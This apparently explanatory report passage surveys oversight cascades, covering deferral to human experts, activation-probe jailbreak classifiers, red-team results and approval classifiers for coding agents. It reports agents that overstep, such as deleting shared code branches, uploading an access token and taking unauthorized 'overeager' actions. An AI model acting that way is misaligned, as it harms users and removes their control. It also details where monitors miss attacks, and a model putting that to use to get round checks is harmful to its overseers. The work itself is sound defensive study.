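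When losses differ between cases, the company should rank them by expected saving, not by chance of harm. A case with a 0.5% chance of losing $50,000 should go to the expert before one with a 2% chance of losing $5,000.

Okati and colleagues proved a similar result for experts whose accuracy varies. When the number of reviews is capped, the best policy is to send the expert the cases where the model's expected error exceeds the expert's by the most. The cap determines how large that difference must be.

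*Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (Wu, Kher and Smyth, 2026) extends this to several reviewers, human or AI, who each take a set share of the work. Each reviewer has a shadow price, and each case goes to the reviewer whose expected accuracy minus that price is highest. An excellent reviewer in high demand has a high shadow price, so they receive the cases where their advantage over the others is largest, which are not necessarily the cases the others find hardest.

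After each case, Wu and colleagues' system updates its estimate of the reviewer's accuracy on similar cases. It also tracks workloads and becomes less likely to choose a reviewer who has received more than their share. They tested it on images, text and tables of data, mostly with pairs of reviewers. In one test, the reviewers were two models trained on medical images from different hospitals, and the images to classify came from a third. When each model took half the work, the error rate was about 23%. A benchmark method that had access to the test images in advance, and had no workload limits, reached 16%. Their system made fewer errors than random assignment in every pairing they tested, including one between a person and an image-recognition model. It didn't always beat the better reviewer working alone, because the workload limits sometimes forced it to give cases to the weaker one.

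A major limitation for oversight is that the system received the right answer immediately after every decision. A social platform rarely finds out whether a post it cleared was harmful, and a bank may not discover a fraud for months. Wu and colleagues note that delayed and noisier feedback would make practical use harder.

Alves and colleagues, most of whom work at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, studied a more realistic version of the problem. An alert model flagged suspicious bank account applications, and their method divided these between a classifier and nine analysts. The classifier estimates the chance of fraud, and a second model estimates each analyst's chance of being right about each application. The second model can learn this from past applications that only one analyst reviewed. The method trains both models to give more weight to expensive mistakes. A solver then looks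 for the assignment with the highest overall chance of correct decisions, within each analyst's workload limit.

The applications were artificial but modeled on real ones, and about 1.1% were fraudulent. The analysts were simulated. The researchers tried six scenarios, with different numbers of alerts and different costs for false alarms. These are the results for their main cost assumption, under which a false alarm costs 5.7% as much as a missed fraud. The figures are costs per 100 alerts, counting one missed fraud as 1:

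| Who decides | Fewer alerts | More alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Reject every flagged application | 4.79 | 5.27 |
| Classifier alone | 4.58 | 4.01 |
| Random assignment | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| An earlier learning-to-defer method | 3.63 | 3.55 |
| Alves and colleagues' method | 3.4 | 3.19 |

Alves and colleagues report that their method reduced the cost of mistakes by an average of 8.4% across the six scenarios. It did significantly better than the earlier method in five scenarios, but no better than random assignment in the sixth. Where false alarms cost least, the model of the analysts did worse than chance at ranking cases by how likely the analysts were to be right.

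The experiment shows the value of giving each alert to the right reviewer, but not how many alerts need a human. The researchers gave the classifier and each analyst roughly equal shares, so people handled about 90% of the alerts even though the classifier could have taken more. They also warn that such a system may send the hardest cases to the best analysts and so make them look worse than their colleagues. To evaluate analysts fairly, they suggest periodically giving everyone some cases at random.

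### Why stakes and confidence need separate scores

If a first check is 99% confident that a $5,000 payment is legitimate, the remaining 1% chance of fraud is still well above the 0.2% threshold, so the payment needs a review. If a check is only 60% confident that a comment isn't spam, and the spam would do $5 worth of damage, a review saves $1.80 on average and costs $10, so it isn't worth doing. A system that escalated only low-confidence cases would get both decisions wrong.

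*Tiered Agentic Oversight* proposes a system of AI agents that review medical cases. One agent decides which specialist roles a case needs, such as pharmacist or cardiologist, and another assigns these roles to up to three tiers. The lowest tier has up to three agents, the next up to two and the top one. Each agent gives a risk level from low to critical, a confidence score from 0 to 1, its reasoning and whether it recommends escalation. Any one agent can propose escalation, but the next tier can refuse the case. In the experiments, the middle tier accepted 85% of the cases that the lowest tier proposed to escalate, and the top tier accepted 70% of those from the middle tier. A final agent then combines all the opinions into a decision.

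The system requests a human clinician mainly when the risk is high, so the agents' confidence was typically higher in cases with such a request than in cases without one. The confidence score measures how sure an agent is of its risk rating, and an agent that is 95% confident that a patient is in danger has a very good reason to call a doctor. A system that escalated only when confidence was low would have left many of these cases without human review.

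The researchers compared the whole system with ten other ways of using the same language model, such as asking it directly or having several copies debate. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, four of the five tests gave these results:

| Test | Tiered system | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate responses to risky medical prompts | 64.6% | 60.6% |
| Multiple-choice questions on physical and mental health | 92.0% | 91.3% |
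| Triage decisions that follow a given ethical principle | 62.0% | 57.1% |
| Resistance to images designed to provoke unsafe answers | 90.3% | 89.2% |

The tiered system's lead is most convincing on triage. Its leads on multiple-choice questions and images are smaller than its reported margins of error. The fifth test used unethical medical requests, and its result is hard to interpret because the paper describes lower scores as safer but ranks higher ones as better. In a comparison using a cheaper model, the extra reviewing made the tiered system cost about six times as much per question as a direct answer and take 19 seconds instead of 4.

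Removing the lowest tier did the most damage, which fits the point that a first check limits everything after it. But that tier had three agents and the top tier only one, so removing it also took away more of the system. More surprisingly, putting the strongest model at the bottom worked almost as well as using it in every tier, while putting the weakest there, as most cascades do to save money, was less safe.

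Six doctors also judged 20 triage scenarios. The system alone got 8 right. The doctors' feedback raised this to 12 and made none of its right answers wrong. The doctors agreed moderately on which cases had needed human oversight, but hardly at all on whether the system had dealt with the main safety risks. With only 20 scenarios, this is weak evidence that the system asks for help at the right times.

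One weakness of the design is that the whole team is chosen at the start and no one can be added later. If a dangerous case looks simple at the first assessment and no one is recruited for the higher tiers, the agents can't escalate it.

### Rules that no score can override

Some losses are so large that almost any risk justifies a review. If a mistake would cost $10 million, a $10 review is justified when the chance of a mistake is above about 1 in 900,000. To be reasonably sure that a type of action is safer than that, a company would need records of about 2.7 million such actions, none of them harmful. Few companies have that much experience of actions like deleting customer databases. A rule that always sends these actions to a person is simpler than the formula and leads to nearly the same decisions.

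Fixed rules also keep working when the risk score is wrong. A fraudster may find wording that makes a classifier rate a payment request as harmless, but the wording doesn't change the amount or the destination country, so a rule based on those facts is much harder to evade. This protection works only if a low score never cancels a review that a rule requires. Scores can still add reviews for cases that no rule covers.

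A list of rules covers only the dangers that someone thought of. A rule about deleting files doesn't stop an AI agent from overwriting them with blank ones, and a rule about payments above $10,000 doesn't catch twenty payments of $9,000. *Tiered Agentic Oversight* argues that simple fixed rules are a poor fit for medicine, where the risk depends on the patient. For example, a normal dose of a drug can be dangerous for someone with kidney failure.

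Adding more escalation rules helps up to a point, but each one uses expert reviews that riskier cases may need. A company can add a catch-all rule that escalates any unfamiliar kind of action. To apply it, though, the system has to recognize unfamiliar actions, usually by using another score that can be wrong.

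## How well do cheap classifiers screen what people ask of AI models?

Companies that offer AI chatbots try to block requests for help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, but these requests are rare among a huge number of harmless ones. A second language model can check every conversation, but Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that this can double the cost of running the chatbot if the second model is about as capable as the first. Google DeepMind, where they work, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, both use a much cheaper first check.

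### How an activation probe works

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, every layer of the model produces a long list of numbers called activations, which the model uses to predict the next token. An *activation probe* is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input. Engineers train it on activations from conversations they have labeled harmful or harmless. The simplest kind, a *linear probe*, multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1.

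Probes need little extra computation because they reuse activations the chatbot already computes, whereas a separate classifier has to process the whole conversation again. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares the two using Google's Gemma models. A linear probe on every layer of a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Even a small separate model, with 4 billion parameters, needs about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

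Probes have drawbacks too. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) notes that a probe is tied to one version of a model, so it may stop working properly after an update. *GateWatch* (2026) adds that a probe's decisions are hard to interpret and that costs rise when a company runs many probes at once. A shortage of harmful examples may be less of a problem. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) reports that a few can be enough if there are plenty of harmless ones, although one of its main tests was spam detection, which is easy for modern models.

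### Anthropic's earlier designs

Anthropic's first system, from January 2025, screened users' requests with one classifier and the chatbot's responses with another, and did not use probes. To train the classifiers, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*) wrote a list of rules about permitted and forbidden content, which they called a constitution, and had a language model generate examples from it. Both classifiers ran on all traffic and either could block it, so the system was a layered defence rather than a cascade.

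In automated tests, a model with classifiers refused more than 95% of *jailbreaks*, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Without the classifiers, the model refused 14%. But the classifiers increased computing costs by 23.7% and caused an extra 0.38% of requests in real traffic to be refused.

Cunningham and colleagues then replaced the two classifiers with one that judges each response together with the request, because some harmful answers look harmless on their own. This *exchange classifier* was harder to evade but used 50% more compute. To reduce that, they built a cascade in which a smaller classifier checked every exchange and passed about 10% to a model three times its size. The smaller classifier accounted for 77% of the cascade's compute, so the obvious next step was a first check that used less.

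### Anthropic's probe cascade, step by step

The system that Cunningham and colleagues built for Claude Sonnet 4.5 starts with a linear probe, which scores every exchange while Claude is processing the request and writing the answer. The score is a moving average over recent tokens, so a single odd word is unlikely to trigger it. If the score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe 55% and the classifier 45%, and blocks the exchange if the result is too high.

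The probe was hard to train because each label applied to a whole exchange, while the probe has to score every token. A conversation that ends with a harmful answer may begin with ordinary chemistry, and standard training would penalize the probe for rating that beginning as harmless. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave the most weight to the points where the probe was most confident of harm, which also heavily penalizes confident false alarms.

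A *shadow deployment* in December 2025 ran the new system on real traffic alongside the existing one. Of every 100,000 exchanges, the probe escalated about 5,500 and the full system flagged about 50 for refusal. Even if all 50 were harmless, the false-alarm rate would be about 0.05%. The system's recall is unknown, because nobody knows how many harmful requests the traffic contained.

To measure how well each design resisted attack, Anthropic paid outside testers to try to break it, a practice known as *red-teaming*. The testers had eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a serious success if it got answers to more than five of them, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer. Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs:

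| Design | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Serious successes per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and response classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe cascade | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The probe cascade costs about a fortieth as much as the exchange classifier, but only part of that saving comes from tiering. The exchange classifier used an older model, and Cunningham and colleagues report that updating the model alone cut its cost to a third. Tiering accounts for the remaining factor of about 14. By the cost formula, a free first check that escalates 5.5% of cases would cut the cost by a factor of 18. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the probe cascade would add about 1% to the cost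 of running Claude Opus 4.

The same announcement reports an 87% drop in refusals from the January 2025 rate of 0.38%. The first row of the table is a later implementation of the January 2025 design, which refused only 0.073% of traffic. Refusals fell by about a third from that lower rate, and the probe cascade refuses slightly more than the two designs in between.

### Is the probe cascade harder to break?

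A cascade normally misses more than its expert tier would if that tier checked everything. The probe cascade may be an exception because its final decision uses both the probe's score and the classifier's, and the two make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues tested this on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming. The probe's scores correlated less with an ordinary classifier's scores than two ordinary classifiers' scores did with each other. Averaging the probe's score with the Haiku classifier's stopped more attacks than either did alone. They chose the best weights using the same test data, but equal weights worked nearly as well.

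By itself, the probe let through about 1.4% of the attacks, fewer than the smaller classifier from the earlier cascade and almost as few as the Haiku classifier. However, it flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

The red-teaming results are encouraging, but they are based on small numbers of serious attacks. Testers found 13 on the first design in 695,000 attempts, 2 on the exchange classifier in 226,000, 5 on the earlier cascade in 569,000 and 1 on the probe cascade in 198,000. If the probe cascade were no better than the first design, testers would still have about a 12% chance of finding at most one serious attack in 198,000 attempts, assuming discoveries are independent. The tests also differed, since Anthropic changed some of the questions and the payment rules between rounds, and the designs protected different Claude models.

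In more than 1,700 hours, no tester found an attack on the probe cascade that got the model to answer all eight questions in enough detail. Paid testers hadn't found a comparably complete attack on the earlier cascade either, but experts outside the payment program did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Failing to find such an attack in one round of testing is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

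OpenAI uses a different first check for dangerous biology. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a fast classifier first checks whether a conversation is about biology. If it is, a second classifier that uses more compute checks it for harm. Recognizing a topic is easier than recognizing a disguised attack, but this kind of filter also escalates harmless questions from biology students.

### Google DeepMind's probes

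Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect when people ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to detect because people who defend computer systems ask many of the same questions as attackers. The probes use a single layer near the middle of the model, whereas Anthropic's probe uses every layer.

Their cascade has two thresholds, like TikTok's system for videos. Prompts that score between the two go to a second copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which judges them using written instructions. The probe alone decides the rest.

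To compare methods, Kramár and colleagues combined several error rates into a weighted average. They counted false alarms on ordinary prompts 10 times as much as misses, because nearly all real prompts are harmless. They counted false alarms on legitimate security questions less than misses. On this measure, Flash's error was 2.04% when it checked everything, and the probe's was 2.64% at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The cascade did slightly better than Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost.

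The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the cascade may not be more accurate than Flash. It is safer to conclude that it performs about as well for far less money. The exact saving is unclear. Kramár and colleagues report in their main text that the cascade sends about 8% of prompts to Flash, but they give a figure of about 3% in an appendix. Sending 8% would cost about a twelfth as much as sending everything, not a fiftieth, unless those prompts were much shorter than average.

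### Long inputs and determined attackers

The probes' biggest weakness was long inputs. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes only on short prompts, but Gemini accepts about a million tokens, enough for several large collections of computer code. The table shows the percentage of attacks that three of the methods missed:

| Type of attack | Simple linear probe | Google's selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
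|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompts | 14% | 9% | 9% |
| Very long prompts | 99% | 3% | 6% |
| Conversations with several turns | 63% | 26% | 14% |
| Publicly known jailbreaks | 70% | 2% | 9% |
| New attacks designed to evade detection | 48% | 42% | 21% |

The simple probe averages its scores over the whole prompt, so a harmful sentence among a million harmless tokens hardly changes the result. The selected probe averages scores over ten tokens at a time and uses the highest average, so a longer prompt gives it more chances to raise a false alarm. One design that relied on the highest scores flagged 82% of long harmless prompts, while the selected probe flagged 1.2%. Training a probe on long prompts also worked, but was 22 times as expensive.

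Kramár and colleagues also tested a linear probe with a moving average, similar to the one in Anthropic's system. It missed 2% of the long attacks but flagged 14% of the long harmless prompts. Anthropic's probe uses more layers and a different training method, so it may do better. Cunningham and colleagues compared probes on conversations of at most 20,000 tokens, so they did not test much longer ones in that comparison.

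Kramár and colleagues state that their probe techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of attackers who adapt to the defense. The cascade offers limited protection against these attackers because it never sends Flash the attacks that score below the lower threshold. Flash also missed a fifth of the new attacks in the test.

The study covers only one kind of misuse, and the probes examine users' prompts but not Gemini's answers. Google has used the findings to add probes to the public version of Gemini.

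### What happens after a flag

In OpenAI's procedure for threats of violence, trained reviewers read flagged conversations before the company bans anyone, but Anthropic's probe cascade decides without human review. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, a flagged request goes to a less capable model by default. If users turn this off, the conversation pauses and they can edit the message or send it to another model themselves. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes a gentler automated intervention, in which the system can add instructions that change how Claude responds if a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware.

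A false alarm does less harm when it switches the user to another model than when it causes a refusal, which justifies a lower threshold. But false alarms mainly affect certain users, and a system that rarely interrupts the average user can still be a serious obstacle for a biologist or chemist. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports on independent tests of Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model with similar safeguards. On a set of graduate-level science questions, its score dropped from 93% to 56% when testers counted refusals by the safeguards as wrong answers.

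People do much of their work before or after the automatic screening. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes a manual process for vetting customers who want access without the classifiers for legitimate work. One life sciences company could have up to 10,000 such exemptions. Anthropic also pays outside hackers up to $45,000 for each new attack that works across many questions, and hires firms to search for such attacks online. It had fixed all but the most recent of the attacks it knew of, though more slowly than it had hoped.

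Anthropic had also planned to check conversations afterwards with slower, more accurate classifiers to find attacks that the live system had missed. The February report says the company "de-emphasized" this because the results had not been useful enough to act on. However, ConductAtlas quotes an August 2026 version of Anthropic's safety policy that still lists monitoring conversations afterwards as a source of data for updating the classifiers.

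Human investigators also look for misuse across conversations and accounts. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes operations that its investigators disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. They used their findings to improve the safeguards and shared some findings with the authorities. Routine enforcement is separate and much larger in scale. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025, or almost 8,000 a day. People would struggle to examine that many accounts closely.

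### When the first check is switched off

Even an accurate probe that takes little compute can't screen traffic that never reaches it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes such a failure, which Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. For eleven months, the company's blocking classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging, so no flags reached any reviewer.

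Anthropic later used another cascade to look for harm. Claude Sonnet 5 checked everything the contractors had written and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Most came from Anthropic's own teams or from red-teaming. Employees read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. But the red-teaming sample can't show what the model missed in the contractors' ordinary conversations. Anthropic concluded that there was now an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us."

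## Can automated checks stand in for a person approving an AI agent's actions?

An AI agent can do damage while carrying out a harmless request, so screening requests is not enough. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, can edit files, run commands and use the internet from a programmer's computer. Anthropic's March 2026 article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists some incidents at the company. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of code from a shared server. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to restructure a live database.

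Claude Code originally dealt with this risk by asking the user before it ran a command or changed a file. But users approved 93% of these requests, and Anthropic warns that people stop paying close attention over time. Some users turned the requests off. As a compromise, the company introduced auto mode, in which a classifier approves or blocks actions for the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced it on March 24 as a preview for some customers. In August it became the default on most individual and team subscriptions, and according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a later version made it the default on every plan.

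### How auto mode decides

Many actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code first applies any rules the user has set to allow or forbid particular actions. Reading and searching files needs no approval because it changes nothing. Edits inside the project folder also go ahead, since programmers can review them later using version control, which keeps a history of changes. However, edits to sensitive files, such as Claude Code's own settings, go to the classifier. Anthropic's product documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, lists these exceptions.

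Everything else also goes to the classifier, including shell commands (text instructions to the operating system), web requests and changes outside the project folder. The classifier is a language model that works in two stages. It first gives a one-word answer on whether to block the action, with instructions to block if in doubt. If the answer is no, the action runs. Otherwise, the model considers the same material again, reasoning step by step. If the answer is still to block, the action does not run and the agent has to look for a safer way to do its job.

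The first stage therefore does the initial screening, and the second takes the place of expert review. Claude Code goes back to asking the user only after 3 blocked actions in a row or 20 in one session, so users mostly hear about sessions in which the agent is stuck, and rarely about a single doubtful action. Unattended sessions have no user to ask. In March, Anthropic wrote that these sessions would end at that limit. According to later documentation, the blocked action doesn't run but the agent keeps working.

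A user's own rules could easily defeat this arrangement. Someone tired of prompts may have allowed every command that starts with "python", and a Python program can do almost anything. Auto mode suspends rules this broad.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it that the user had already agreed to something. It also doesn't receive the contents of files and web pages the agent has read, because a web page might contain instructions that an attacker planted to take control of the agent (*prompt injection*). A separate tool scans incoming material for such instructions and warns the agent about them.

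When Anthropic included the explanations and contents, the classifier got worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. Leaving out the user's messages along with the explanations and contents meant that the classifier missed even fewer of these actions, but it then blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

### What the second stage gains and loses

In the March article, Anthropic reported how often the classifier made each kind of mistake. The harmless actions in the tests came from employees' ordinary use of Claude Code. The "overeager" actions were real cases in which the agent tried to do something dangerous that the user had not authorized. Anthropic artificially generated the attempts to leak data.

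| | False alarms on 10,000 real actions | Misses on 52 overeager actions | Misses on 1,000 attempts to leak data |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage made false alarms much rarer but more than doubled the misses, because it can only cancel flags, not add them, as in other cascades where both tiers have to flag a case. Here it canceled about 95% of the false alarms and about 11% of the correct flags on overeager actions.

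In this case, a second check by the same model removed 19 of every 20 false alarms, although Noumi and colleagues warned that such a check adds little. One likely reason it helped is that the model can reason in the second stage but not in the first.

Without the second stage, auto mode would hardly have reduced interruptions. Its false-alarm rate would have been 8.5%, so a session would reach the limit of 20 blocks after about 235 harmless actions, and the user would be answering prompts again. With the second stage, the rate is 0.4%, and a session would reach the limit after about 5,000 harmless actions. An occasional false alarm does little harm, since the agent usually finds another way to proceed.

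The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it is based on only 52 actions, 9 of which were missed. The true rate for actions like these could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The sample may also be too easy, because it came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or a later check had flagged it, which leaves out any harm that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the agent might try to overwrite the code's shared history. The request is related to the action but doesn't authorize it. The classifier also sometimes treated one earlier approval as permission for similar actions. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the instructions, but found no change that did more good than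 harm.

### Auto mode compared with people

People also miss dangerous actions, so a miss rate of 17% is less alarming than it sounds. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company hired 1,053 testers through a research firm to do coding work in a prepared environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring. Partway through, the software replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it.

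The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the full comparison:

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 |

Auto mode allowed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers stopped only 6 of them. If the testers had reviewed everything auto mode allowed, the share of dangerous commands stopped would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%. If their mistakes had been independent of auto mode's, they would have stopped about 16 of the 116. The commands auto mode missed were apparently also hard for people to recognize as dangerous.

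The share of dangerous commands that testers stopped also fell, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. This fits the idea that frequent prompts make people careless.

By August, users were approving 97% of permission requests. That figure is weaker evidence of carelessness than it seems, because most requests are harmless. If 1 action in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of all actions. The planted commands are more informative because every one should have been stopped.

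Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. So for many users, the realistic alternative to auto mode is no review.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from customers who had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database. Harm of level 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

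This comparison is less convincing than the experiment. Users choose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged. If the systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, that mode's rate would look lower even if it were no safer.

### How much the experiment proves

Anthropic, which commissioned the experiment and published the results, had an interest in showing that its product worked. The testers also had little reason to protect a project that wasn't theirs, though knowing they were being watched may have made them more careful than usual. The gap is so large that these doubts probably don't reverse the result. Even if programmers working on their own code were four times as good at spotting danger, they would stop only about 54% of the commands.

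The experiment didn't report false alarms for either side, and a system that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The March results make it unlikely that auto mode did well simply by blocking too much, although Anthropic had changed the classifier by then.

Independent research supports the finding that people approve actions carelessly. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems approved actions this way more often than those who didn't. The survey relied on self-reports, and the sample was not representative.

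*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by the researcher Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Participants had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far. Some wrote rules in advance instead of approving each action, but these rules blocked fewer such actions than either individual approval or automated review.

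The evidence suggests that auto mode stops more of the clearly dangerous commands than people do when they click through prompts while trying to get something else done. It doesn't show that auto mode is better than a careful expert. Anthropic acknowledged in March that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who examines every action.

### Harm that the command doesn't reveal

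Many real commands are less clearly dangerous than the planted ones. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks and found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic had, partly because some harmful actions were file edits that never reached the classifier.

Even when an action reaches the classifier, its text may not show what it will do. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) gives an example in which an agent follows a package's instructions to download some files before running a test, and the download tool steals the user's data. The command looks like ordinary preparation, and Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could stop the attack. He accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but asks for more independent confirmation of its safety.

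A command such as "make clean" runs instructions stored in a project file, so it may delete only temporary files in one project and the entire source code in another. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of problem in *Shall We Approve?* and built Caper, a system that runs each command in an isolated copy of the project, without internet access, and records what happens. A language model then compares these effects with what the user asked for. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, Caper restores the earlier copy and tells the agent why.

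The evaluation used 682 tasks in which a normal request could lead to harm, and another 102 in which the tool the user asked the agent to run secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each of the 102 had a harmless version with the same request and command, to measure false alarms.

| Approval method | Harm in 682 ordinary tasks | Harm in 102 tasks with a hidden danger | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
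| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | — |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |

The researchers ran auto mode with its own rules and two stages but replaced both the agent and the classifier with other companies' models, so these figures don't measure the product that Anthropic's customers use. The agent without approval also ran in different software, so the comparison with auto mode isn't exact. Caper and auto mode used the same software and models, so comparing them shows how much it helps to see a command's effects. Not seeing those effects would handicap a human approver too, since a person who reads only "make clean" can't tell which files it will delete.

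Caper can't undo anything that has left the isolated copy, so it has to block internet access during the trial run. An attacker could also write a tool that detects the trial and does nothing harmful until it ends.

Anthropic has started to give its classifier more information about a command's likely effects. For example, Claude Code now checks for unsaved work before an action that could destroy it, and checks whether code is about to go to a public or a private location. Anthropic made changes like these after Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier's miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%, and the classifier improved even on attacks that Apollo had kept secret from Anthropic.

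### How OpenAI's Auto-review differs

OpenAI has a similar feature for Codex, its coding agent. Codex works in a *sandbox*, a restricted environment that limits which files it can change and, by default, blocks internet access. It can act without approval inside the sandbox, but must request approval to do anything outside it, such as download a file. In the Auto-review mode that OpenAI released in April 2026, a second AI agent, rather than the user, answers these requests.

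*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates automated review with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The automated reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. Codex found a safer alternative in 4 of the denied cases and stopped to ask the user in the other 3. With manual approval, Codex would have interrupted the user 720 times.

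The first tier here is a technical barrier, whereas in Claude Code it is partly a model's quick judgment. A barrier doesn't depend on recognizing danger, and an agent can't persuade it to allow an action. But it doesn't stop harm the agent can do inside the sandbox, such as ruining the project's own files. According to *Shall We Approve?*, most of the harm in its tests would never have reached OpenAI's reviewer because it could be done inside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues add that an agent with hidden bad intentions could act inside the sandbox or make a harmful request look innocent.

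The two systems also give their reviewers different information. According to OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, its reviewer can read the agent's messages to the user and the output of the agent's tools, but not the agent's private reasoning. The reviewer can also look things up, though it rarely does. It therefore has more context than Anthropic's classifier, but is also more exposed to misleading text.

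| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| No model review | Reading files and most edits in the project folder | Anything the sandbox allows |
| Review | A quick yes or no, then reasoning if the answer is yes | One reviewer that reasons about every request |
| Limit on repeated denials | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |
| When the agent reaches the limit | The user approves actions again | Codex stops its current work |

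OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent went too far. Anthropic's classifier caught 83% of real cases, so the two rates can't be compared directly. OpenAI's reviewer also approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved, which shows that it rarely interrupts people. Some of those requests may still have been harmful, since users may have approved them without reading them.

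Anthropic paid a company called Trajectory Labs to test both products against the same 72 prompt injections, trying each one ten times. Anthropic reports that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against its three newest models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review.

This result reflects the underlying models more than the approval systems. With no safeguards, the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models, which left auto mode almost nothing to stop. They succeeded 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, and Auto-review stopped more than two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review, which might do better.

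### Which approvals to leave to people

When Anthropic made auto mode the default, it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Users can enforce this with a rule that makes Claude Code ask before certain actions, even in auto mode. Telling the agent "don't deploy until I've checked" is less reliable. The classifier takes such instructions into account, but Claude Code shortens long conversations to save space and may remove the instruction. For a guarantee, Anthropic recommends a rule that forbids the action outright.

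People may also do better when they review larger decisions. Claude Code can present a plan before starting work, and users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of requests for individual actions. Many of the rejections probably have nothing to do with safety, because a user may prefer a different design. But the higher rate suggests that people read plans more attentively.

Asking for approval less often would not be enough by itself. Testers in the August experiment approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, before they had seen many prompts. Someone approving a change to a live database needs to know what the command will do, which data it affects and whether anyone can undo it.

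## Which software changes need a human reviewer?

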